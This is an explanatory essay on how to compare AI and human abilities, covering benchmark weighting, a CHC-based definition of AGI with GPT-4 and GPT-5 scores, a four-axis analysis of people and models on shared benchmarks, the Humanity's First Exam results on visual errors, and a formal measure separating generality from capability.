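In a position paper that first appeared in 2025, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They propose developing new tests for traits that distinguish AI models, and checking whether those tests predict the models' behavior.

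Some critics accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but object to treating an average score as a measurement of intelligence. MMLU, a popular knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Improving a model's accuracy in law by 10 percentage points therefore adds about as many correct answers as improving its accuracy in chemistry by 58 points, though nothing about intelligence makes law that much more important.

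Others think that theories of human ability are useful as checklists. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. They adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities into ten areas, each worth 10 percent. These were the scores in October 2025:

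| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

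GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. An adult with that profile would have a severe brain injury. The scores are more than a year old and don't describe the best current models, but they show how badly a mathematics test alone could have misled someone about GPT-5's other abilities.

A checklist depends less on measurement invariance than an IQ score does. We can test directly whether a system can remember a story after a delay, without assuming that its memory works like a person's or that good memory goes with good reasoning. The total score is harder to interpret. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with excellent speed and no lasting memory would earn 9 points for its speed, even though the lack of memory might undermine everything else it does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that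 the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

The checklist may also miss abilities that all healthy adults have and a machine lacks, because the factors it is based on reflect only differences between people. Hendrycks and colleagues partly correct for this by including tests of common sense and of whether a machine makes up facts.

### People and AI models on the same benchmarks

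Another approach is to put the scores of people and AI systems in one table and look for the abilities that best explain them. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI model a single number, and researchers have tried adding groups of people to the same scale. One number doesn't work well for both, because if people outscore a model on one benchmark, the scale has to place them higher, and it then predicts that they outscore the model on every other benchmark.

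Most people score almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and very badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. On the GPQA Diamond science benchmark, skilled people without special training in the subject scored 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Experts scored 81 percent, and the best model scored 95 percent.

An analysis from September 2026 therefore gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, which represent how much it depends on each ability. The method multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with the difficulty to predict a score. The test-takers include nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

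| Axis | Typical benchmarks | The best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, very hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, easier quizzes | Below people |

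The last result is probably an artifact, because nobody had run the newest models on these old quizzes. The lead in science also needs careful interpretation, because the benchmarks reward wide recall, and a person who knows one field deeply can do excellent research without being able to answer questions about the others.

The four-axis version predicted held-back scores much better than the one-axis version, which is good evidence that people and models differ in more than overall level. But their positions on each axis are uncertain, because only 6 percent of the table was filled in. The method had to estimate four abilities from about six scores for the average test-taker.

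With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis found two different sets of axes. The researchers got a single set only after requiring experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis and assuming that newer models in a family would usually be better than older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below average adults in fluid intelligence.

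Experts had mostly taken hard benchmarks, while other people had mostly taken easy ones. So the finding that experts lead the models in fluid intelligence depends partly on an assumption that people who are better than others at one thing are at least as good as them at everything else. The analysis also uses the same weights and difficulty for a benchmark whether a person or a model takes it. This assumes measurement invariance, so the results can't be evidence for it.

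### Easy questions and famous theorems

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for questions that people find easy and models get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, grouped into sets of an original and three close variants. The researchers kept a set only if at least three of four people had solved the original, and chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had sometimes failed.

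They then gave the exam to 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. They also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 86 percent on this measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

Some drop is inevitable, because if each answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61 percent of the time. The models did better than that because they tended to fail the same question repeatedly, though they usually answered its variants correctly. When one of the 12 best models failed any of the four questions in a group, it usually failed only one. A model that could not count objects at all would fail all four, so these models mostly have the ability but use it unreliably.

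The results don't show that people are more reliable. With only pen and paper or a plain notepad, people answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got. The researchers didn't test people on the variants or ask them to repeat a question. If each of a person's answers had an independent 91 percent chance of being right, that person would get 16 in a row only about a fifth of the time. The exam also doesn't measure how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that had caused trouble.

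It is more informative about the kinds of mistakes models make. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the 18 models, and more reasoning helped little with these. With longer reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found weak vision in models. The best of eight models answered only 66 percent of its 2,876 visual questions correctly within three tries, although the questions had been checked to be solvable by people.

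Kelly and colleagues also compared which kinds of question were hardest for people and for models, and found a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The comparison is rough because people answered a larger set of questions than the models did. Still, the correlation should have been positive if the same kinds were hard for both.

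In the autumn of 2026, AI also produced a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. We could safely assume that a mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis can count coffee mugs, but the same assumption about an AI system, though usually right, would be less safe.

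Part of the contrast comes from how we judge success. A system only has to find a proof once. It can make thousands of failed attempts if a proof checker rejects them, and the proof that passes is as good as one found on the first try. Someone who asks a model to count the mugs in a photograph usually has no such checker and sees only one answer. On the exam, too, the best models almost always solved at least one question in a group when they had 16 tries. Proving a famous theorem is evidence of the best a system can do, which may be far better than what it does reliably.

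### Separating generality from capability

Researchers often call such an uneven ability profile "jagged". We can measure how uneven a system is with the generality measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed. They separate generality from capability, which is how far an agent gets on a scale of difficulty. If ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves, then:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

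spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows as failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones become more common. These four imaginary agents attempt tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
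|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6, nothing harder | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All four agents have the same capability, but how much we could infer from a single test result differs greatly between them. If the first agent solves a task of difficulty 4.9, we know it can solve every easier task, but we would be wrong to expect the last agent to solve a task of difficulty 2 because it solved one of difficulty 9.

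Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had worked on letter series, where the task is to find the missing or next letter. They based difficulty on how much computation it takes to generate the series, so it didn't depend on who took the test. Two programs that looked for simple arithmetic patterns did very well overall but, like the kind of machine Descartes had in mind, were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed those patterns but failed easy series that followed others.

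On another test, though, simple learning programs were more general than people and about as capable. Greater capability also doesn't reliably bring greater generality. In nine of 13 comparisons involving people, other animals or machines, the two had a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2.

The result depends heavily on how we measure difficulty. A model that proves theorems but miscounts mugs has low generality if we rank tasks by how many people fail them. Ranking tasks by how many models fail them makes people look uneven instead, because they can count the mugs but can't answer the science questions. An independent scale, like the one for letter series, favors neither group, but researchers would need one that covers both proofs and pictures. Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings are a step toward such a scale, but so far they apply only to text questions, and most of the models' errors on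 Humanity's First Exam involved images.
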